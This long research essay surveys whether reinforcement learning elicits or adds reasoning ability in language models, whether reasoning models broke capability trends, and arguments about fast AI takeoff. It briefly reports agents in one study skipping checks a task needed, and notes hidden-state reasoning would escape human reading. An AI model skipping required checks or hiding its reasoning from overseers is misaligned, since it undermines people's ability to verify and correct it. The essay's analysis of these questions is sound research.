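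Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had sound solutions to five of six such problems, excluding one unclear case. These samples are small, but the programming results support them, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

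Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, similar to that of its own more typical solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. Their main result is stronger evidence, and it suggests that ordinary RLVR on small open models mostly makes existing ability reliable. It is weaker evidence about longer training, and they leave open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

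### One problem, or a few nudges

If RLVR mostly brings out existing ability, it should need very little new information. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematical base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. The model's score on the MATH-500 competition problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

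Another problem that worked well was to find the wind speed that would put a certain pressure on a sail. The base model could usually do everything except the final cube root, and the answer in the training data was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7). The model soon solved the problem nearly every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising. After about 1,400 updates, it filled its solution to the sail problem with gibberish in several languages but still did well on the test.

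One problem can't teach a model competition mathematics, so most of that ability must have been there already. But the base model's score of 36.0% was misleadingly low. Rewarding the model only for varied output, without checking answers, raised its score by 27.4 points. Wang and colleagues also found that some of the gain from RLVR came from putting answers in the format the test required.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered the base model without changing its parameters. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they found a direction that made the base model write that kind of step when they added it to the model's activations. The base model then wrote the solutions. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the trained model's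 activations determined which direction to add.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering the base version closed about 76% of the gap to the trained version on three sets of maths problems, while affecting only 5–12% of tokens. Steering raised the 32-billion-parameter base model's score on GSM8K from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the trained model's 97.2%. Steering in random directions made the base model worse, so the improvement depended on the choice of directions. On harder problems, steering closed only about half of the gap for the two larger models.

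Steering recovered only about 11% of the gap for five models trained wholly or partly on written reasoning. That reasoning usually came from a stronger model, a method called distillation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches new kinds of reasoning step, while reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows. The poor recovery could also mean that their method failed to find the right directions in those models. But Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different test, in which a distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts.

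Knowing when to use a step is a large part of reasoning. A student who knows every method of integration but can't tell which one an integral needs will fail the exam. So even if Venhoff and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning may have added the judgement of when to use each step, which makes the steps useful.

### From never to nearly always

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability comes from problems that the base model fails no matter how many times it tries. An early claim of this kind came from ProRL, which trained a model for unusually long. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL's gains on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on, but note that the training used a large mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned and why.

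They therefore built puzzles inspired by Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have read the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. An instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. If the puzzles were all equally hard, a success rate above about one in 4,000 would probably have produced at least one success.

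Ordinary RLVR failed, as one would expect when no attempt earns a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This helped at first, but progress soon stalled with almost no complete solutions. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

This is hard to describe as making an existing ability more reliable. Calling it elicitation because the model must have had some tiny chance of success would make almost any learning count as elicitation. The partial credit matters more, because it identified which failed programs were nearly right, and a checker that looks only at final answers can't provide that information. To test how far such training transfers, Sun and colleagues used separate tasks in which models write programs that simulate bouncing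 balls. Trained models did better on harder versions of these tasks and on new combinations of skills, but still struggled when a problem needed a different kind of strategy.

### Combining known skills

Practical problems more often require a new combination of familiar skills than a new programming language. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeats, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". The model first learned each function separately. The researchers then hid the definitions and trained the model with RLVR on problems that apply two functions in turn.

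The model's accuracy on functions it had not combined in training rose from about 5% to 30% for chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% for chains of four. Training the model on single functions, or training it to imitate its own correct solutions to two-function problems, produced almost no improvement. The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as long as the model had already learned the game's basic operations.

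Thirty percent is still far from mastery, since a model that got each function right 90% of the time and combined them perfectly would score about 73% on chains of three. But on these harder chains, the trained model stayed ahead even when both models had many attempts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that tests like Yue's contain so many problems the base model can already solve that the average score hides new skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found progress that pass@k doesn't reveal. They sorted Countdown solutions by the structure of the calculation and found that trained models could use structures they had not seen in training.

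Other experiments suggest that this works only under certain conditions:

- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately could usually do both, but failed in nearly all cases when a problem needed them together. Yuan and colleagues put this down to the lack of combined problems in the training.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) supports that explanation. Training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.
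- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to longer chains only if earlier tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, there was no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills.

The last result conflicts with Yuan's, possibly because *Select and Improve* used chains of three to five parts for reinforcement learning, while Yuan and colleagues started with two. A model that can't yet combine parts may occasionally get a chain of two right and earn a reward, but will hardly ever get a chain of five right.

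### Comparing the explanations on one model

These studies used different models and tests, so their results are hard to combine. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations on one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using 120 AIME problems. RLVR had raised the model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. For each explanation, they changed how the base model chose its tokens in the way the explanation suggests, then measured how much of the gain this recovered.

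The simplest explanation for the gain from reinforcement learning is that it only sharpens the base model's preferences. One test of this sampled the base model's solutions in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so that a solution twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. On the easier MATH-500, this recovered 18–27% of the gain in three models, but on the AIME it did no better than always taking the most probable token.

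Next, they let the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. The base model wrote everything else. These are the main results:

| How the researchers changed the base model's output | AIME score on one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.0 |
| First word always "Alright" | 13.2 |
| "Alright", then the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7 |
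| The trained model's first choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4 |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 |
| The trained model alone, for comparison | 19.3 |

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and that one word recovered 35% of the gain. This is good evidence for elicitation, because the word contains no mathematics. But the later choices contributed more, and the base model's own first choices couldn't replace them. Inserting "Wait" by rule more than halved the score, although the trained model used the word almost six times per solution. The benefit evidently depends on where a model stops to check. Most of the changed tokens were ordinary words, so reflection probably doesn't explain the whole gain either.

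A typical solution in this experiment had about 6,200 tokens, so even at four percent the trained model chose about 250 of them, and each choice affected everything that followed.

Yue's main finding held up. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. But the combination of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model alone, though not clearly more than the base model. So RLVR can improve a model's choices without a loss of variety. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, which would favour the base model because its answers varied more.

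Of the explanations that Zhang and colleagues tested, simple sharpening and the mere use of reflective words have the least support. The best supported is that training changes a small share of decisions, most of which the base model would not make by itself. This fits Venhoff's idea that a trained model learns when to use familiar steps, but the experiment doesn't test that idea directly. It also can't show that the trained model found solutions beyond the base model's reach. The model was also small and trained for 460 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

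On present evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems the base model already solves sometimes. It can also add new skills when problems are just beyond the model's reach and the rewards lead it toward solutions in stages. These results don't show how much each effect contributed to the gains in the largest reasoning models, which outsiders can test only as finished products.

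### An experiment on what the base model lacks

To settle the question, researchers would need a base model whose training text they could search, and a second version of it trained without chatbot answers or worked solutions. They would invent several families of puzzles and give the base model good prompts, a few examples and many thousands of attempts at each puzzle. They would need to check the reasoning as well as the answers, and allow equal computing power to the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning, because the latter writes longer solutions.

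*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that training has extended a model's ability if the trained model solves problems that its base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts. If the trained model does better only with few attempts, training has made it more likely to give solutions that the base model could already find.

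The training should cover only some of the puzzle families and last long enough to be comparable with R1-Zero's. Some copies of the model should receive partial credit and others should be scored only on the final answer, to show how much the ability depends on hints in the reward. If the trained models solved puzzles from families left out of training, which the base model had always failed, reinforcement learning would have added something general. If they improved only on the families used in training, it would have added skills one at a time.

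## Whether reasoning models broke the trend

Gradualists expect no jump of several years' progress without a similarly large increase in spending, and outsiders can look for such a jump using only test scores and release dates. The first reasoning models were about a year ahead of the earlier trend, and later ones moved further ahead because reasoning models also improved faster. But progress may have sped up before the first reasoning model came out.

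### A step and a steeper slope

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a statistical study of four measures of AI capability. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The others are the length of task that AI agents can complete, an index of maths tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a programming test.

Such an index can keep rising after models have mastered the easier tests. The maths index gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and sets the chance of a right answer at

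1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and a model two units stronger is right 88% of the time. Ability has no upper limit on this scale, so a jump of ten years is at least possible.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one was a line with at most one bend, and five curved upwards at different rates. The eighth was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier models, used it to predict scores over the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process. It judged the curves by these predictions rather than by how well they fit the older data.

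The pair of lines predicted best across three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, and a smooth curve has no step, so this result doesn't clearly count against Christiano.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate are mostly about mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up as much.

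### The jump in years

Epoch AI has since repeated the ECI comparison with data from September 2026. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024. It scored 142.7, while the best non-reasoning model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. At 6 points a year, the gap of 7.5 points is worth 1.25 years. Other reasonable comparisons give similar answers:

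| Comparison | Gap in points | Years at 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and the non-reasoning trend, September 2024 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| The two fitted trends, September 2024 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| o1 and the non-reasoning trend, December 2024 | 8.4 | 1.4 |

The scores are uncertain. The 90% interval is 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 124.3 to 136.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The jump is 0.7 years between the nearest ends of the two intervals and 3.2 years between the farthest. The true jump is unlikely to be near 3.2 years, because two other non-reasoning models from that autumn scored 132.7 and 134.3.

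All of these figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. Ten years at the old rate would be 60 points, but Claude Fable 5, the best model in the data, released in June 2026, is only 36 points above GPT-4.

The faster rate of improvement has mattered more than the initial jump. If non-reasoning models had kept gaining 6 points a year after GPT-4.5, they would have reached about 143 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, roughly three years ahead of that line. The 143 figure is an extrapolation because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

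The rate of 6 points a year averages a slow period and a faster one. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, then by 10 points in under 11 months, or about 11 points a year. Measured against that faster rate, o1 was only about eight months ahead, and the later rate of 14 points a year looks much less like a break. The slow period may partly reflect measurement error, because GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Some of the later non-reasoning models may also have learned from the output of reasoning models, as DeepSeek-V3 did.

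### What the gain was worth in computing power

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the size of the step in a different way, as the compute-equivalent gain of o1 over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. It based the estimate on an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models. The estimated gain was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

Across three tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 100, with a central figure of about 10. At Aschenbrenner's rate of a factor of ten a year, the central figure equals one year of progress, close to the estimate from the ECI, and the full range runs from zero to two years. Chain-of-thought prompting had produced gains of a similar size on some maths problems, but reasoning training helped on a wider range of tests. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined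 showed essentially no improvement. Tests with little gain included writing fiction and guessing where someone took a photograph.

Epoch AI calls parts of its own method "quite suspicious", for several reasons:

- Nobody outside the companies knows for certain which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.
- There are few data points, and some models may have seen the test questions in training.
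- The curve leaves out other improvements in training methods, which could make the estimate too low.
- Reasoning models write much longer answers, so the result depends on how long they are allowed to think.

Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computing power used for training, so this gain, unlike GPT-3's, did not come from a large increase in training compute. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking turned on as without it, which raises the cost of every answer.

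### Better training or longer thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work with or without extended thinking, which lets researchers try to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of extended thinking. Epoch AI assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. On that assumption, training alone accounted for about half the gain, and turning on extended thinking accounted for the other half. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so a total gain of 10 would mean a factor of about 3 from each.

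The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), argued that this overstates the effect of training. Even with extended thinking off, the newer model produced about twice as many tokens as the older one, so part of its advantage came from longer answers. Ord therefore plotted the newer model's scores against output length. Each tenfold increase in length added a roughly constant number of points. The older model's score fell slightly below this line, and he counted only that shortfall as the effect of training.

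| Test | Points gained at equal length | Further points from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, hard school competition problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, practice problems for the AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's correction for length seems right, but his figures come from one pair of models and rely on the same guess about how those models are related. The line also can't stay straight as scores approach 0% or 100%, though training still had the smaller share when he fitted an S-shaped curve. His percentages are in different units from Epoch AI's even split, because he divided up percentage points and Epoch AI divided up a multiple of computing power.

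Neither calculation shows what would have happened without the training. According to Ord, reinforcement learning taught the model to make productive use of chains up to 30 times as long. If the extra tokens would not have helped the older model, the gain from longer thinking also depended on the training. Researchers could test this by giving the older model the same number of tokens, spread over many attempts, and taking its most common answer.

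His result matters for the gradualist test because longer thinking is a kind of spending. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also reports that the gains came largely with longer outputs, but it finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a research-level maths test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold.

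Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that a model may use more tokens because it is doing bigger jobs. If a job that takes a person ten hours costs ten times as much as a one-hour job for both people and models, the model has not become more expensive relative to the person. The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, but its graphs use invented data. Measuring the model's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same job would show whether the suggestion is right.

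### When the trend changed

Much of the argument about dates concerns a metric from METR called the time horizon. METR records or estimates how long people with relevant skills take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% success. METR (2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

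Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every 196 days. Among models from 2023 onwards it doubled every 131 days, and among those from 2024 onwards every 89 days. At those rates, the horizon multiplies by about 3.6, 7 and 17 each year. Part of the speed-up depends on the choice of tasks. With an older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The newer set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, which made the trend line steeper.

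Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the older METR data and found that progress sped up by 40% in October 2024, a month after o1-preview's release. The same method applied to the ECI dates the acceleration to 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 to 15 points a year. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before o1-preview's release. Similar fits by other people to METR's figures also date the acceleration to spring 2024.

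The individual horizons in the older data support an early change. GPT-4 Turbo's horizon was 6.6 minutes in April 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 18.7 minutes in June, before any reasoning model was available. In September o1-preview reached 22.2 minutes, but an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it in October with 29.6 minutes. In December o1 reached 39.2 minutes, but its lead over the updated Sonnet equals only about 80 days of progress at the long-run doubling time, and the two models' intervals overlap heavily.

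The April date for the ECI is less reliable than it looks, though, because the two lines in that fit have to meet, so it can't represent a sudden step. Epoch AI's later lines, which don't have to meet, are 4.7 points apart in September 2024 and cross in early February if extended backwards. Forcing the lines to meet would therefore tend to put the break months too early, even if nothing had changed until o1-preview.

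One of the 17 models used to estimate the April date also seems to be misdated. In the earlier data, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 132.3 in May 2024. In the later data, the May version scores 127.2, and an update released in September scores 132.7. Placing the higher score in May would have made the estimated break earlier.

If progress did speed up in spring 2024, long chains of thought can't be the whole cause. RLHF is a poor candidate, because InstructGPT was two years old by then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering, which led some people to suspect that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on programming tasks without training the model to write long chains. Better-chosen training text is another possibility. Companies may also have begun to focus on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, which would raise the ECI and the time horizon together without equal gains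 on other tasks. Even after September 2024, longer thinking, heavier reinforcement learning and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months, so their effects can't be separated by release date.

### Separating a step from a lasting change

If o1 had been a single step, later models should have improved at the old rate of 6 points a year, starting from o1's score. The best model of June 2026 would then have scored about 152 on the ECI. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with an interval of 159 to 166, so a single step at o1 does not explain the later ECI scores.

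A temporary boost lasting several years is much harder to rule out. Companies began with little reinforcement learning and increased it quickly, which would look like a permanently steeper slope until the increase slowed. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models reaches about 170 at the start of 2027 and 184 a year later. If progress fell back to 6 points a year in 2027, the score would be about 176 at the end of that year. The prediction interval for a single new model is already about ten points wide at the start of 2027, so it would take several releases to tell a temporary boost from a permanent one.

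Researchers could test each new model at several fixed output lengths. If scores rose at every length, training would still be making models better at using the same number of tokens. If scores rose only because the longest outputs kept getting longer, most of the new slope would come from longer thinking. Researchers could also measure the missing trend from before 2024 by running older, openly published models on tests of writing and other work that programs can't easily grade.

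The time horizon measure mainly lacks long tasks with reliable timings. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve, so it is consistent with either a steep slope or a much gentler one.

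## What the cases suggest about future jumps

None of the gains described so far clearly amounted to more than a few years of progress. The best-known argument for expecting a far larger gain is based on human evolution.

### From chimpanzees to humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, which left time for natural selection to add only a limited number of genes, yet only humans run power stations. If a small change to an ape's brain had that effect, a small change to an AI system might have a similar one. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says that humans gained generality. Natural selection shaped their brains for making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains later mastered the chemistry and metallurgy needed for a nuclear plant. He takes this as strong evidence that a small change in design can produce abilities in many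 fields at once.

Christiano had already answered this in his 2018 essay. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on technology, science or culture, so evolution could leave simple improvements in those skills unused. Passing on knowledge mostly helps the group, while selection acts on individuals and doesn't favor skills because they will be useful many generations later. But AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they are likely to make such improvements as they go, and usefulness should rise steadily.

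In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo thought this reply depended on two claims: that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to AI. He gave the first a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. If the reply needs both, and they are independent, it has only a 15% chance of being right. A commenter asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He answered that he was rebutting a rebuttal of one piece of evidence for an argument, and so had left out most of what mattered.

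Ngo doubted the claim about animals partly because culture may be of little use to a species that copies badly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill dies out at the first failure, it reaches an average of 1/(1 − *p*) learners, counting the one who fails. That is 10 learners if *p* is 0.90 and 20 if it is 0.95, so a small improvement in copying doubles how long the skill lasts. Culture might therefore take off abruptly even if a breeder selected apes for it. A commenter objected that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. Each skill might catch on suddenly while the number of skills a group can keep rises smoothly, much as a loss curve can be smooth even when it combines many separate breakthroughs.

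He doubted the claim about people because researchers overlook things too, as when the field dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. Developers also train systems on what they can measure and hope that other skills follow. A commenter who calls himself Rohin replied that what people optimise for matters more than how well they optimise. A physicist may pick up abstract algebra fast after years of studying something else, but nobody would call those years a failed attempt to learn algebra. As long as people judge AI systems by their usefulness, Rohin would expect usefulness to rise continuously, even if people were as bad at optimising as evolution.

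GPT-3 is a small test of this. Its training rewarded only next-token prediction, and few-shot learning came as a by-product, as culture did for apes. Christiano thinks such by-products are the abilities most likely to jump, but on some tasks the benefit of examples grew fairly steadily with model size. Yudkowsky conceded in Ngo and Yudkowsky that GPT-3's shallow abilities were "some evidence" for a view close to Christiano's.

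*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* instead attributes the human leap to culture, which let each generation keep part of what the last one had learned. Before culture, animals passed on their genes but almost nothing they had learned. Language models can't repeat that leap, because they already start from what people have written down. But a model usually loses whatever it works out in a conversation when the conversation ends, and several researchers expect the next leap to come from fixing that.

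### How quickly people found and copied each change

| Change | Earlier public version | Extra cost | When others had it | Works on existing models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning (GPT-3, May 2020) | GPT-2's weak version, 15 months before | Over 100 times as many parameters | Google described a model of similar size about 16 months later | No |
| Instruction tuning (FLAN, autumn 2021) | "TL;DR:" in GPT-2, over two years before | Under 2% of pre-training compute, for InstructGPT | T0 came a month after FLAN | Yes |
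| Chain-of-thought prompting (January 2022) | AI Dungeon players, 18 months before | No training, but longer answers | At once | Yes |
| Reasoning training (o1-preview, September 2024) | Training on worked solutions, from 2017 | Probably under 20% of training compute | About ten weeks for a preview, four months for DeepSeek-R1 | Yes |

Every change had a public precursor, as Christiano would expect. But chain-of-thought prompting was easy to try, and it still went largely unused for 18 months after players stumbled on it. That supports Ngo's doubt that people pursue every simple change. Gradualists can reply that few people were then working on prompts, and that the technique barely raised the best score on school maths problems.

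The reasoning models show how fast rivals can follow. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview appeared in November. The forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* judged it stronger than o1-preview on mathematics, similar on coding and weaker on other tasks. Its writer had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind. Hu (2024), in *Exploring OpenAI O1 Model Replication*, also listed two other Chinese reasoning models, Kimi K0-Math and Qwen QwQ. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* the licence let anyone train new models on its output. *Gemini Thinks Faster* describes Google's reasoning model as a version of the existing Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Google didn't need a new base model.

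Copying this fast makes it harder for one company to gain a decisive advantage from a published method. However, the ten weeks are counted from OpenAI's release, not from when it discovered the method. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so its private lead may have been a year or more. Rivals also learn from a public release that the idea works, which saves them from exploring many that don't. A company that used such a method only internally might stay ahead for much longer.

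### Four successes are a small sample

These cases are famous because they worked. Nobody has counted the simple tricks that looked just as promising in 2020 and led nowhere, so we can't estimate from the record how often an early sign is followed by a large gain. The record is even weaker evidence about rare, enormous jumps. If one in five such changes caused an enormous jump, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing none in four changes.

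The cases also aren't independent, because all of them rely on models that had learned from a vast amount of human writing. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the AI governance group Oxford Martin AIGI, Toby Ord argues that this training gave the models their surprising breadth. He estimates that late in pre-training, each token gives a model about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, a reward of right or wrong gives at most one bit for a whole solution when the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.29 bits when it succeeds 5% of the time. If a solution takes 10,000 tokens, pre-training therefore provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token.

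Ord infers that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the subjects its developers choose, but will produce fewer general abilities that surprise the developers, as GPT-3's did. He admits that a limit on available information doesn't determine how much a model learns, or how useful it is. Reasoning training helped on most of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, which counts somewhat against his prediction. But developers tend to target the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and his prediction is about other tasks.

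### How much room reasoning training had left

OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1 and released it four months later. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, while the total compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that, if the early pace continued, reasoning compute would reach the limit set by total training compute, perhaps within a year. After that, reasoning compute could grow only as fast as the total, and progress might slow.

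Rough numbers support that timing. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations and cost around $1 million, while the largest training runs took over 10²⁶ operations. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, it would close that gap of about 170 times in nine months. The estimate for R1 is uncertain, and o1 and o3 may have used more compute. Epoch AI also said that developers might run out of suitable problems first, or that better data and algorithms might keep progress fast after compute growth slowed.

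Outsiders still can't check the forecast directly. Epoch AI wrote in a 2026 essay that there is too little public data on the compute used after pre-training to work out a trend. Progress on the ECI had not visibly slowed by September 2026, so either companies had not reached the limit, or they had reached it and found other improvements. The published scores don't show which is true, and the two possibilities imply different things about 2027.

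### Candidates for the next unlock

The most discussed candidate is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release without losing earlier abilities. Training a released model on new material tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Products that seem to remember a user mostly look things up in saved notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, explains that a solution could in theory let a single model learn every job done on a computer.

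The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and didn't expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that it was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that the companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would make little sense if they were close to a system that learns on the job as people do.

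Some doubters think models can do without continual learning. Nathan Lambert expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without it, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI would transform the world even if models never learned continually. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out a similar argument, that long contexts and good retrieval may be enough, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Others think LLMs are missing much more. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

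Google has published the longest series of proposals. Its Titans design (2024) adds a small memory module that changes its own parameters when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning (2025) gives a network parts that change at different speeds. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that this was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. In October 2026 Google described a "sleep" phase, in which a model moves recent information into newly activated parameters and then practises on examples it generates. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model learned to translate a series of new languages with almost no loss on the earlier ones. The paper had been public for about a year before Google promoted it.

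Comparisons from 2026 don't suggest that one small change will be enough. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that compressing the context saved resources but did little to help models learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use was best at absorbing updated facts, but noisy rewards disrupted it. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), agents that kept their past experience explored less but sometimes skipped checks that the new task needed. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a field that now spreads learning across parameters, memory, stored skills and the surrounding software. On this evidence, Douglas's forecast hadn't clearly come true by November 2026, though people could disagree about what counts as "satisfying".

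Reasoning in hidden states is the other main candidate. A model that writes a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on at most about 17 bits to its next step, while an internal vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold about 65,000. But He and colleagues point out that a fixed number of hidden steps still has a fixed limit. OpenAI's Astra reportedly reasons this way to some extent, though nobody outside the company can say how much that contributed. A gain from hidden reasoning would also be harder to detect than one from chain of thought, because no one can read the steps.

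### How soon, and whether AI researchers would speed it up

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) disputes some sceptics' conclusion that general AI is far off because it needs a completely new approach. Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb usually stated as giving something that has lasted *T* years a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting *t* more. Transformers have led for nine years, so their chance of leading for another three is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor by then. The rule ignores everything specific to AI, so it is little more than a reason not to be confident in a long delay.

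Alexander adds that the transformer took five years to reach ChatGPT mostly because companies had to scale it up, and that they could give its successor today's computing power almost at once. Ngo similarly suggested in 2020 that insights might be worth more when more compute is available. The 2026 essay from Epoch AI reports evidence for this from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10²³, though the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of that scale. If other methods behave similarly, a change that would have caused a modest jump in 2017 could cause a large one now.

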